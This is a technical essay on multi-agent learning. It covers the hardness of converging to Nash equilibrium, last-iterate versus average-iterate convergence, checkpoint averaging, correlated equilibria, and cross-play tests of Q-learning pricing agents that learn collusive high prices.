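*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that whether a rule converges depends heavily on the definition of convergence. Most people would call a rule convergent if play from every starting point tends to some Nash equilibrium. Every game, degenerate or not, has such a rule, which is to pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. In the loop game this rule fails only the stricter test. That test requires all the equilibria to be at rest, so suppose we slow the rule to a stop at each of them. Small nudges can then carry play round the loop and off the far side, and the rule brings it back across the interior. The interior points on this route are chain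 recurrent but are not equilibria. This is a real defect if stability under noise matters, but it is a much weaker result than the claim that players can never reach equilibrium.

Moving straight towards an equilibrium requires finding it first. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. Few computer scientists expect PPAD to equal P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. Biggar and colleagues prove that computing even one step of the straight-line rule is as hard as finding an equilibrium. The step gives a line on which the equilibrium lies, and they show how to find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. If computers could calculate the step in polynomial time, they could also find equilibria in polynomial time, and P would equal PPAD.

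They also construct a quite different convergent rule for non-degenerate games and show that, if its steps were efficiently computable, NP would equal RP, another unlikely equality between complexity classes. A third result concerns rules with efficiently computable steps and an equally efficiently computable measure of progress that falls whenever play is out of equilibrium. Such a rule can exist for all games only if PPAD equals CLS, a class of problems solvable by following a continuous function downhill.

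Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule whose steps are quick to compute and that converges to Nash equilibrium in every game would imply P = PPAD. This is harder to prove than it looks, because such a rule might take exponentially many steps and so would not immediately give a fast way to find equilibria. They also show that the usual proof method, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it at chosen points, probably can't settle the question.

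For a developer who controls all the agents, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required. In a small game, the developer can compute an equilibrium directly and train the agents towards it. In a large game, the developer uses gradients because each step can be computed efficiently. But if the conjecture is true and P differs from PPAD, no deterministic, memoryless rule with efficiently computable steps will converge in every game, even if the developer knows all the reward functions.

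## Which policy is kept when training stops, and is it an equilibrium policy?

Whether training produces an equilibrium policy can depend on which policy the developer keeps. When two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game against each other, the average of each player's strategies over the whole run approaches an equilibrium strategy, even if the current strategies never settle. Many of the classical theorems concern this average. But developers usually deploy the final weights and discard the earlier ones, and these theorems do not imply that the final policy is near an equilibrium.

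### A hundred steps around an equilibrium

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which one player chooses a number x to minimize the product xy, and the other chooses a number y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. This is essentially matching pennies, except that x and y can be any numbers, while probabilities have limits. If x and y measure how far each player's probability of heads is from one half, the expected payoffs in matching pennies are proportional to xy.

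Suppose both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment:

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηy(t), y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx(t).

If we square both equations and add them, the cross terms cancel, and we find that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by the square root of 1.01. After 100 steps the players are about 64 percent further away than when they started, so a developer would do better to keep the initial strategies than the final ones.

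By then the players have circled the equilibrium about one and a half times. They have been on every side of it, so their deviations from it largely cancel out, and the average of the 100 positions is only about a quarter as far from the equilibrium as the starting point.

In this example the average does not stay close to the equilibrium, because the spiral keeps widening. After 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started, and their average is about 1.45 times as far. Averaging works if the path stays bounded, and Gidel and colleagues show that it stays bounded if the players take turns, with y responding to the new value of x. The players still circle without converging, but the distance between their average and the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. According to *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret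 Matching Algorithms* (2026), taking turns often works better in practical self-play too, though theorists only partly understand its convergence.

### Average, last, random and best

To compare policies from the same run, we need a measure of how far each is from equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the usual one is the duality gap, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, use it to define three kinds of convergence besides that of the average:

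- **Last iterate:** the gap of the current strategies shrinks as training goes on.
- **Random iterate:** the expected gap shrinks for a step drawn uniformly from the run so far.
- **Best iterate:** the smallest gap reached so far shrinks.

A guarantee for the last iterate implies a similar one for a random iterate, which in turn implies one for the best iterate.

A random iterate is easy to confuse with the average iterate, but it can have a much larger gap. Suppose a run of rock-paper-scissors leaves three checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights. One always plays rock, one always plays paper, and one always plays scissors. If the agent secretly draws a new checkpoint before every game, it plays each action a third of the time, and no opponent can beat it on average. This is the average iterate, which is an equilibrium and so has a gap of zero. If the developer instead draws one checkpoint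 and deploys it permanently, an opponent who notices can win every game, so the expected gap of a random iterate is as large as possible.

### Averaging neural networks

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints does not average their policies, though it is the obvious way to keep an average. Suppose an agent has two actions and its policy is a softmax of two logits. One checkpoint plays the first action with probability 0.99 and another plays it with probability 0.5. The average probability is 0.745, but averaging the logits gives 0.91. The relation between weights and behaviour is much less regular in a deep network.

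Averaging the action probabilities separately at every decision is also wrong if a game has several moves. Suppose one poker checkpoint always folds at its first decision but would raise later if it got that far, while another always stays in and then calls. An agent that plays each checkpoint in half its games never raises. If we average their probabilities at the later decision, the resulting policy raises half the time it gets there. The correct average weights each checkpoint by how likely that checkpoint is to reach the decision.

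One remedy is to train another network to imitate the average strategy. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) does this for poker. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) tracks each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done at each decision, and favours actions with high regret. In the deep version, a neural network estimates these regrets, and a separate network learns the average strategy from samples collected throughout training. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) still uses a separate network for the average.

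The network that imitates the average policy introduces errors. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) compared this network with the exact average policy in a large poker game. The absolute differences between their action probabilities summed to 0.012 on average at the first decision and 0.175 after five actions. The network has fewer samples of later decisions to learn from.

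Steinberger instead keeps every network from the training run and draws one at the start of each game. The agent uses that network until the game ends, which automatically gives each network the right weight at later decisions. If the networks estimate the regrets perfectly, this reproduces the average strategy exactly, and an opponent cannot tell from the play that the agent is drawing networks. In matches between the two, this agent clearly beat one that used the imitation network, although both used the same regret networks.

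Storage is not a serious problem for small networks. Each poker network had fewer than 100,000 weights, so 25,000 of them would fit in 10 gigabytes. Keeping only a random sample of checkpoints saves space, but in a small poker game it made progress stall and oscillate, even with up to 1,000 networks in the sample.

For language models, however, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, consider it prohibitive to store and run every past version. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 70-billion-weight model takes 140 gigabytes, and 25,000 copies would take 3.5 million gigabytes. Drawing one copy per conversation would avoid running them all but would need just as much storage. This is a strong practical reason to want a training method whose final policy is itself close to equilibrium.

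### Making the final policy converge

Gidel and colleagues describe one such method, extrapolation. Each player calculates where an ordinary step would lead, finds the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original position. In the xy game, each player thus responds to where the other is heading. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, so with η = 0.1, the players are about 39 percent closer after 100 steps. Extrapolation requires two gradient calculations per step, but a variant needs only one because it reuses the previous gradient. Methods of this kind are called optimistic.

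Another approach is regularisation, which penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy. Suppose the players in the xy game start at x = 1 and y = 0, and each is penalised by 0.05 times the squared distance from its own starting value. Simultaneous steps of 0.1 now spiral inwards, but they settle at the equilibrium of the penalised game, about 0.1 away from the true equilibrium. Making the penalty ten times weaker brings this point ten times closer, but steps of 0.1 then spiral outwards again. To spiral inwards, the steps must be smaller than about 0.02, which makes training slower.

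The reference policy can change during training. The training method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, periodically replaces its reference with a recent snapshot of the policy (Savcı, 2026). *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) uses the running average of past policies instead. Savcı proves that this method converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium, but only conjectures that it converges from any starting point. In experiments, it helped only in games where ordinary self-play cycles instead of converging.

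*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive test of final policies. It tests whether ordinary policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used PPO, can compete with methods derived from fictitious play, CFR and double oracle, which repeatedly adds a best response to a growing pool of policies. Ordinary methods usually include a bonus for random behaviour and a limit on how far each update can move the policy. Both resemble the regularisation that helps the last iterate converge, so these methods may avoid the cycling of naive self-play that led many researchers to assume they would fail in games with hidden information.

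Rudolph and colleagues trained agents on five two-player zero-sum games: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They measured exploitability (half the duality gap), which is what a worst-case opponent would win on average if it played each side half the time. They tried 50 settings for each of seven algorithms in each game, then retrained the best five settings with ten new random seeds. Across 7,000 runs, the three ordinary policy-gradient methods were the hardest to exploit.

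This is good evidence that a developer can keep the final weights in such games, provided the training is well tuned. The main weakness is that Rudolph and colleagues tested only one algorithm from each of the three rival families, and four of the five games are similar. They also stopped every run at 10 million steps, although preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability was still falling for all the algorithms, so some rivals might have caught up with more training.

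The same problem arises when developers train language models on human preferences. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If a model always gives the same answer, another answer beats it two-thirds of the time. A model that gives each answer equally often wins half its comparisons against any other model, and this policy is the Nash equilibrium of the preference game.

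The method of Zhou and colleagues combines extrapolation with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Its final policy converges quickly to the regularised game's equilibrium, and can get within ε of the original game's equilibrium in roughly 1/ε updates. These results assume that the policy has a separate weight for every possible answer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves last-iterate convergence for policies with a more realistic parametrisation.

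### When the last policy takes too long

A proof that the last iterate eventually converges can be of little practical use. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) showed this for optimistic multiplicative weights, an algorithm that resembles natural-gradient training of a softmax policy. Each action's logit is proportional to the sum of its past payoffs, with the latest payoff counted twice. In the paper's example, Row pays Column the amount shown, and δ is a small positive number.

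| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.5 + δ | 0.5 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

If δ is 0.01, then in equilibrium Row plays Top about 99 percent of the time and Column plays Left slightly less than half the time. Both players start by choosing each action with equal probability. Column soon moves to Right, and Row responds by moving to Top. Left is now better for Column, but only by about δ per round, so Column takes on the order of 1/δ rounds to move back to Left. In each of those rounds, Top looks much better than Bottom to Row, so Top's cumulative payoff advantage becomes very large.

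Column's probability of playing Left then passes its equilibrium value, and Bottom becomes the better choice for Row. But Top is still far ahead in Row's total, so Row keeps playing it and Column keeps moving towards Left. By the time Column nearly always plays Left, Row could gain about half a point per round by switching to Bottom. The duality gap is therefore large after about 1/δ rounds, a number that grows without limit as δ shrinks. So no guarantee that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can hold for this algorithm at a constant step size.

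Optimistic gradient descent does much better. Its gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T in every zero-sum matrix game. It updates the probabilities directly and keeps them between 0 and 1, so once Row plays Top with certainty, further evidence for Top has no lasting effect. Cai and colleagues call such an algorithm forgetful.

The 2025 study of best and random iterates finds that choosing a random checkpoint does not solve the problem. In the same family of games, the bad rounds come in long blocks, so the average gap over the run is also large. This average can fall as slowly as 1/log T, so reaching 0.01 could take around 10⁴³ rounds, ignoring constants.

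Cai and colleagues proved that the best checkpoint's gap falls at least as fast as T^(−1/6) in games where each player has two actions and an equilibrium uses all of them. On the same rough calculation, the best checkpoint reaches a gap of 0.01 within a trillion rounds. That is still a lot, but it means a run can pass close to the equilibrium long before it settles there.

To make use of this, the developer has to identify the best checkpoint. In a small game, one can calculate every checkpoint's gap exactly, and Rudolph and colleagues needed only 30 to 90 seconds per policy for games with millions of possible decision points. In a larger game, the developer has to train an opponent against each frozen checkpoint. If the opponent fails to exploit it, the checkpoint may be good, or the opponent may not have trained well enough. The developer also has to find the best checkpoint when using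 policy-gradient training in games with hidden information, because *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves only that some checkpoint approaches a regularised equilibrium.

### Turning the average into the last iterate

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to avoid choosing between the average and the last iterate. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm privately but plays the running average of the strategies it produces, so the last strategy played is the algorithm's average iterate.

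The difficulty is that the private algorithm needs to know how each action would have done against the opponent's latest recommended strategy, which the opponent never plays. But expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so a player can work this out. Suppose that an action earned 0.8 against the opponent's first strategy and earns 0.6 against the average of the first two. It must then earn 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4 against the second. In general, if ū(t) is the payoff against the average at round t, the missing payoff is

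u(t) = t·ū(t) − [u(1) + … + u(t−1)].

Applied to optimistic multiplicative weights, this procedure gives a last iterate whose gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, even though the original algorithm's last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly. The players do not need to communicate or know each other's payoffs, but they must all use the procedure, and each must know how every action would have done. A developer still has to average neural networks, since the agent plays the average policy.

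Players who see only the payoff of the action they took learn more slowly. With this limited feedback, Cai and colleagues obtained a rate of T^(−1/5). *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) improved the exponent to −1/4, and *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reached −1/2 for players who also see what their opponents do. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10 billion rounds at T^(−1/5) and 10,000 at T^(−1/2). A developer can easily provide the extra information in self-play because the training program can record both players' actions, as *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) points out.

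Cai and colleagues require guarantees that hold at every round. If only the final round T mattered, players could run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and then play the average of their earlier strategies, which they consider a trivial solution. That objection applies to agents that learn during play, because they receive real payoffs in every round. For training, the solution is adequate if the developer can compute the average, because nobody will deploy the earlier policies.

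### What independent policies lose

In games that are not zero-sum, averaging each player's strategy separately may not give an equilibrium, even when the history of joint play is one. In the game Battle of the Sexes, two people, Row and Column, want to spend the evening together at either a concert or a football match. If both go to the concert, Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If both go to the match, these payoffs are reversed. If they go to different places, both get 0.

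Suppose they went together to the concert on half the recorded evenings and to the match on the other half. Each has averaged 1.5. Row would have averaged 1 by always going to the concert and 0.5 by always going to the match. The same is true for Column with the concert and match swapped. Neither has any regret, so the history is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

If we freeze a policy for each player that reproduces that player's own frequencies, each goes to the concert with probability 1/2, independently of the other. They meet at the concert a quarter of the time and at the match a quarter of the time, so each averages (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75. Row could gain 0.25 by always going to the concert, which would average 1, and Column could gain the same amount by always going to the match. The two policies are therefore not in equilibrium, even though they match the players' frequencies exactly.

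| What the players do | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Best gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go together, half the time to each place | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| Choose independently, half the time each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium (favourite place with probability 2/3) | 0.67 | 0.67 | None |
| Always go to the concert | 2 | 1 | None |

The final policies may be a better choice here. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) studies a class of games that includes this one if we label the actions "my favourite" and "your favourite". As with the gradient learners in Chicken, players who use ordinary multiplicative weights converge to one of the two coordinated outcomes from almost any starting point, but to the mixed equilibrium if their starting probabilities for the relabelled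 actions match and they take small enough steps. In matching pennies, by contrast, only the average policies converge.

Losing the correlation between the players' actions can also help. In Fudenberg and Levine's example of fictitious play, the players switch actions in step and earn nothing. If they randomized independently, playing each action as often as before, they would be in equilibrium and earn 1/2 each on average.

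### Why zero-sum games are different

In a two-player zero-sum game, separate averages are enough, and a short calculation shows why. Let u be Row's payoff, so that Column's is −u, and let x̄ and ȳ be their average strategies over T rounds. When we add the two players' regrets, the payoffs they received cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss. What remains depends only on how well fixed strategies would have done, and since payoffs are linear, a fixed strategy does as well on average against the opponent's whole history as against the opponent's average strategy. Hence

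(Row's regret + Column's regret)/T = max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y).

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the two average strategies. If regret per round shrinks to zero, so does the gap, however correlated the history of play was. Cai, Luo and colleagues prove the same for networks of two-player games in which all the players' payoffs add up to zero.

Battle of the Sexes is not a zero-sum game. Together, the players received 3 per round in the correlated history, but their independent policies earn only 1.5. Regret is measured against the 3, so it does not show that the frozen policies are out of equilibrium.

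With three or more players, payoffs that add up to zero aren't enough. We could add a third player to Battle of the Sexes who makes no decisions and pays the other two their winnings. The game would then be zero-sum, but the couple would face the same problem.

### Deploying a shared signal

To preserve the correlation, the frozen agents need a shared signal. A developer could save both agents' policies at every training step and have the agents draw the same step number before each episode. In Battle of the Sexes, they would then go to the concert together half the time and to the match together the other half, and each would average 1.5. If they drew their step numbers independently, each would again average 0.75.

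Algorithms for finding coarse correlated equilibria in larger games often produce policies of this kind. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, prove that the gain from deviating shrinks in proportion to log T/T for games with many players and states. Their result applies to a joint policy that draws past training steps at random, using randomness that all the players share, and not to policies that each player runs alone.

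Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, distinguish two kinds of coordination. Before play, the agents must agree on which equilibrium to use, which can be a problem for Nash equilibria too. During play, agents in a Nash equilibrium can act independently, but those in a correlated equilibrium need a trusted device like the referee in Chicken. Marris and colleagues train pools of policies and then recommend a whole policy to each player, so the device needs to communicate only once, before the game begins.

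Whether the recommendations must be private depends on the game. Battle of the Sexes needs only a public coin toss, because going to the announced place is a Nash equilibrium whichever side comes up. In Chicken, the referee sometimes tells both drivers to yield. If that were public, each driver would know the other was about to yield and would dare instead. Similarly, an agent that knows which step the others drew can work out their policies and respond to them, so sharing a step number is stable only if every saved combination is a Nash equilibrium or the agents have committed to following the draw.

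A single developer can build such a device into its system, but separate owners have to agree on the device, trust it and give their agents access to it. In a repeated game, the record of past rounds can sometimes serve as the signal. Two frozen agents could choose at random until they first choose the same place, and then alternate between the two places. If each choice is equally likely, the first meeting takes two evenings on average. Neither agent gains by breaking the alternation, because every planned meeting is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. But their policies must take the history as an input, and both agents must have learned during training to use it in the same way.

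## Does coordination learned in training survive a change of partner?

Agents that trained together may have learned to respond to their shared history in matching ways, which agents from separate training runs have had no chance to do. If a developer trains two agents to coordinate, freezes their weights and sells them to customers who will use them with other agents, the two may fail to coordinate with their new partners.

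Chicken shows that this can happen even in a single round. Two drivers with separate weights learn an equilibrium in which one dares and the other yields. Suppose a developer trains many pairs, with Row daring in half of them and Column in the other half, and then randomly matches Row drivers with Column drivers from other runs. In half of the new pairs, one driver dares and the other yields, and they average 4.5 per driver, as every co-trained pair does. In a quarter, both dare and get nothing. In the last quarter, both yield and get 6 each, which is above the co-trained average but is not an equilibrium. The average over all the new pairs is 3.75, even though every driver's policy is a best response to the partner it trained with.

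Changing opponents isn't a problem in two-player zero-sum games. An equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent, so Row's policy from one equilibrium and Column's from another also form an equilibrium. When the players' interests partly coincide, a game may have several equilibria whose policies can't be combined this way. In such a game, we can know that a co-trained pair is in equilibrium and still know little about how either agent will do with a different partner.

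The obvious test is to rematch agents after training. Researchers train several pairs in the same way but with different random seeds, freeze the weights, and compare how well agents do with their own partners and with agents from other runs. If their success depends on the partner they trained with, the coordination is a property of the pair rather than of either policy alone.

### Laser tag

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a standard way to measure this, using a joint policy correlation matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the average total reward when player 1 comes from training run i and player 2 from run j, so the diagonal contains the pairs that trained together. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average off it, the proportional loss from changing partners is (D − O)/D.

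Lanctot and colleagues applied the measure to neural-network agents that moved around a small grid and saw only part of it. In laser tag, an agent that hit the other twice with a beam scored a point and sent the other back to a starting point. On the simplest map, where the agents could see almost everything, co-trained pairs scored 30.44 on average and rematched pairs 20.03, a loss of 34.2 percent. On two other maps the losses were 62.5 and 71.7 percent, and they found that the problem grew as the agents saw less of the map. In a game of collecting apples the loss was only 0.3 percent, presumably because an agent can collect apples well without coordinating.

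Lanctot and colleagues then trained each agent against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner. This cut the loss on the simplest map to 5.5 percent, as the co-trained score fell slightly to 28.20 and the score with agents from other runs rose to 26.63. On the hardest map the loss was still 15 percent. Later researchers have used the same comparison, which they call cross-play, and have trained agents with deliberately varied partners. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) review this work in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* and point out that shuffling partners within a training run is not enough, since agents can overfit to the whole group they train with.

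### Two firms that learn to charge high prices

The most detailed evidence comes from pricing, where a change of partner occurs when a firm trains its pricing agent offline and then meets a competitor's agent in the market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the simulation that most later work uses. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and they set prices simultaneously in every period. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both charge about 1.47 and earn about 0.22 each. If both charged the monopoly price, about 1.92, each would earn about 0.34. But a firm whose rival charges 1.92 could cut its own price to about 1.66 and earn 0.41 in that period, while the rival's profit would fall to 0.20. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each firm has an incentive to undercut the other, although both earn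 more if neither does.

Each firm's agent uses Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. The table has an entry Q(s, a) for each price a that the agent can charge after each pair of last-period prices s. With 15 possible prices there are 225 such pairs and 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the discounted profit from charging a now and the best available prices afterwards. After each period the agent updates the entry it has just used:

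Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[profit + δ max Q(s′, b)],

where s′ is the new pair of prices and the maximum is over all prices b. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. The table takes the place of the weights, and freezing it likewise leaves a fixed policy that still responds to the last prices it has seen.

At first the agents choose prices at random. The probability of a random choice then falls towards zero, and when an agent doesn't choose at random, it charges the price with the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions. A session normally ended once both agents' preferred prices in all 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. On average, profits ended up 85 percent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

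High profits alone could mean that the agents had not learned to profit by undercutting each other. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single period and then let both follow their learned policies. The other agent cut its price in response, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the price cut lowered the discounted profits of the agent that made it. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned a reward-punishment scheme, in which each charges a high price because the other would retaliate if it didn't.

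Calvano and colleagues also found that the agents' profits rose only a little above the Nash level when the agents cared little about future profits or could not remember past prices, conditions under which punishment could not deter them. After a small forced price cut, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argued that this makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain if the prices are merely drifting back to a resting point.

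### Putting the agents with strangers

Calvano and colleagues also rematched their agents, but let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent before the agents began to adapt to each other. Even that 20 percent overstates the remaining coordination, because the agents can choose from only 15 prices, and the gain would be about 12 percent if both charged the lowest available price above the Nash price.

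Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran the test with frozen policies. They used almost the same market, with 20 prices, and trained pairs of agents at eight cost levels. The profit gain in training was between 70 and 87 percent. When they paired agents whose training runs differed only in random seed, average profits fell to about the Nash level and stayed there however long the agents played. When the new rival also had different costs, the average loss was 72 percent by Lanctot and colleagues' measure.

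Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the largest version of the test in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs for two million periods each and measured prices instead of profits, on an index that is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. Co-trained pairs scored 0.669. When frozen agents from different runs were paired at random in 2,000 matchings, they scored 0.134, which is 80 percent lower.

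Matchings between agents whose original pairs had reached the same price did no better, at 0.138, so differences in settled price don't fully explain the result. Suppose two pairs have each settled on 1.78. If one agent from each pair starts at 1.78, both will stay there, because each agent's table still gives 1.78 as the best price in that state. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso started each match from all 225 pairs of prices in turn. From most of these, the co-trained agents would have returned to 1.78 through a sequence of prices that depended on both tables. An agent from another run responds differently to some of those prices, so the new pair usually ends up somewhere else. Eschenbaum and colleagues traced these sequences for individual pairs and saw the same thing.

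### Would undercutting pay?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also used their 1,024 frozen pairs to test whether the agents had learned to punish. They first confirmed Calvano and colleagues' main finding. After one agent was forced to cut its price for one period, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, and both agents returned to their earlier prices in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92 percent). On average, it gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 afterwards.

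They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps the rival. In 960 pairs the rival still cut its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, had seen the same response in a smaller experiment and suspected that the agents were only returning to their usual prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in 914 pairs, all 225 starting states led to the same final price or cycle of prices. These pairs therefore return to their old prices after any disturbance, whether it helps or harms the rival.

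This is weaker evidence against punishment than it seems. A well-designed scheme in which punishment eventually ends would also return prices to their long-run level from every state, and it might punish price increases as well as cuts. Calvano and colleagues had themselves reported that all states led back to the long-run prices in 92 percent of their sessions. Their argument from the further price cuts is not decisive either, because a fixed pair of policies can produce low prices on the way back to high ones for no strategic reason.

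Part of the rival's price cut may also be ordinary competition. When one firm charges less, the other's most profitable price for that period usually falls too, so a firm that wasn't trying to punish would also cut its price. Arslan and colleagues calculated how such a firm would have responded in their own pricing experiments. Counting only cases where the rival could detect the initial cut, the ordinary competitive response accounted for between a third and a half of the apparent punishment in three of their four conditions. In the fourth, it was larger than the apparent punishment.

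The more telling tests examine how agents respond to incentives. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put each agent with a scripted rival that charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then charged the Nash price forever. An agent that had learned to respect threats should have left its price alone, but 77 percent of the agents undercut the rival within four periods and never cooperated again. The researchers also wrote punishment policies by hand in the same table format, and these worked, so the failure wasn't because a table of this size can't express such strategies.

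They then computed the best response to each agent's actual partner. With the partner frozen, this is a one-player problem with 225 states, which a computer can solve exactly. The best response earned 17.5 percent more than the agent's learned policy on average, and 93.7 percent more in the most extreme case. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response. Both agents were doing so in only one of the 1,024 pairs, so only that pair was in Nash equilibrium.

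A forced price cut is unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, even though nearly every agent could gain by deviating. Both results can hold because they involve different deviations. In the forced-cut test, the agent goes straight back to its learned policy after the cut, and that policy may respond badly to the unfamiliar prices that follow. The optimal plan also changes what the agent does in later periods. It might start with the same cut, then cut again or choose a better time to raise the price.

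The same distinction probably explains why Calvano and colleagues found equilibrium play in only about half their sessions, even though the average loss from imperfect play was just 0.2 percent. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand it, Calvano and colleagues' check changes one choice along the usual path, has the agent return to its learned policy, and compares the result with following that policy throughout. If no single change raises the agent's payoff in any state, changing several choices won't either. But a check limited to the states the agents normally visit can miss a better plan that changes several choices in states they rarely reach.

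Training length matters as well. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed time, with prices reset at random every 10,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without resets until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule. For these pairs, the average gain from a best response was 10.4 percent. The gap did not disappear, but five pairs are too few to measure it precisely in fully trained agents.

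### Beliefs that nobody tests

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the agents have reached a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept introduced by Fudenberg and Levine in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player does the best they can given their beliefs. Those beliefs are right about everything the player observes, but may be wrong about what would follow actions that nobody takes. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would actually gain by deviating, whatever the players believe.

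Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price and earn 0.34 a period. One of them believes that if it ever undercut, its rival would charge the Nash price forever. It would then earn 0.41 once and 0.22 in every later period, which at a discount factor of 0.95 is worth about 0.23 a period, so it sensibly keeps its price where it is. The rival would actually keep charging the monopoly price whatever happened, so the firm could earn 0.41 in every period by undercutting. Because it never undercuts, it never sees evidence that its belief is false.

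A Q-learning agent has no explicit beliefs about its rival, but its table of estimated values serves a similar purpose. The agent always chooses the price with the highest estimate. Its estimates are accurate for the prices it charges regularly, because it keeps updating them, but its estimates for other prices may date from a time when its rival was still choosing mostly at random.

These old estimates are hard to correct because agents explore less over time. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, the probability of a random choice after t periods was exp(−0.000004t), which is 1.8 percent after a million periods. Suppose a profitable plan requires two particular prices in succession, and the agent would otherwise choose neither. After a million periods, the chance of trying them from a given period is (0.018/15)², or about one in 670,000. After two million, it is about one in two billion.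 Lopes de Moraes and De Losso write that high prices survive "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay".

They offer this as an interpretation, not a theorem, but it fits the evidence better than a full reward-punishment scheme does. Calvano and colleagues are right that the learned responses make a simple undercut unprofitable, but they went too far in concluding that trained agents leave little scope for exploitation however clever the opponent is. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows that Q-learning can also produce policies with real punishments, including trigger strategies that are in equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. The dispute is therefore about whether the agents in these experiments learned such policies.

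Freezing the tables makes any false estimates permanent. An agent that is still learning can undercut by accident, discover that undercutting is profitable, and do it again. A frozen agent in the same position would earn the extra profit and then return to its old price.

### What more learning restores

If the agents can go on updating after they meet a new partner, much of the coordination comes back.

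| | With training partner | With new partner, frozen | With new partner, after more learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues (profit) | 0.85 | No test | Somewhat below 0.85 |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues (profit) | 0.70 to 0.87 | About 0 for equal costs | About 0.65 to 0.88 per firm, over a range of costs |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (price) | 0.67 | 0.13 | No test |

In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the rematched agents settled down in less than a tenth of the time their original training took, without any random exploration. An agent kept charging a price that had worked with its old partner until its estimate for that price fell below its estimate for another, then switched. The researchers had to turn exploration back on to fully restore the original profits.

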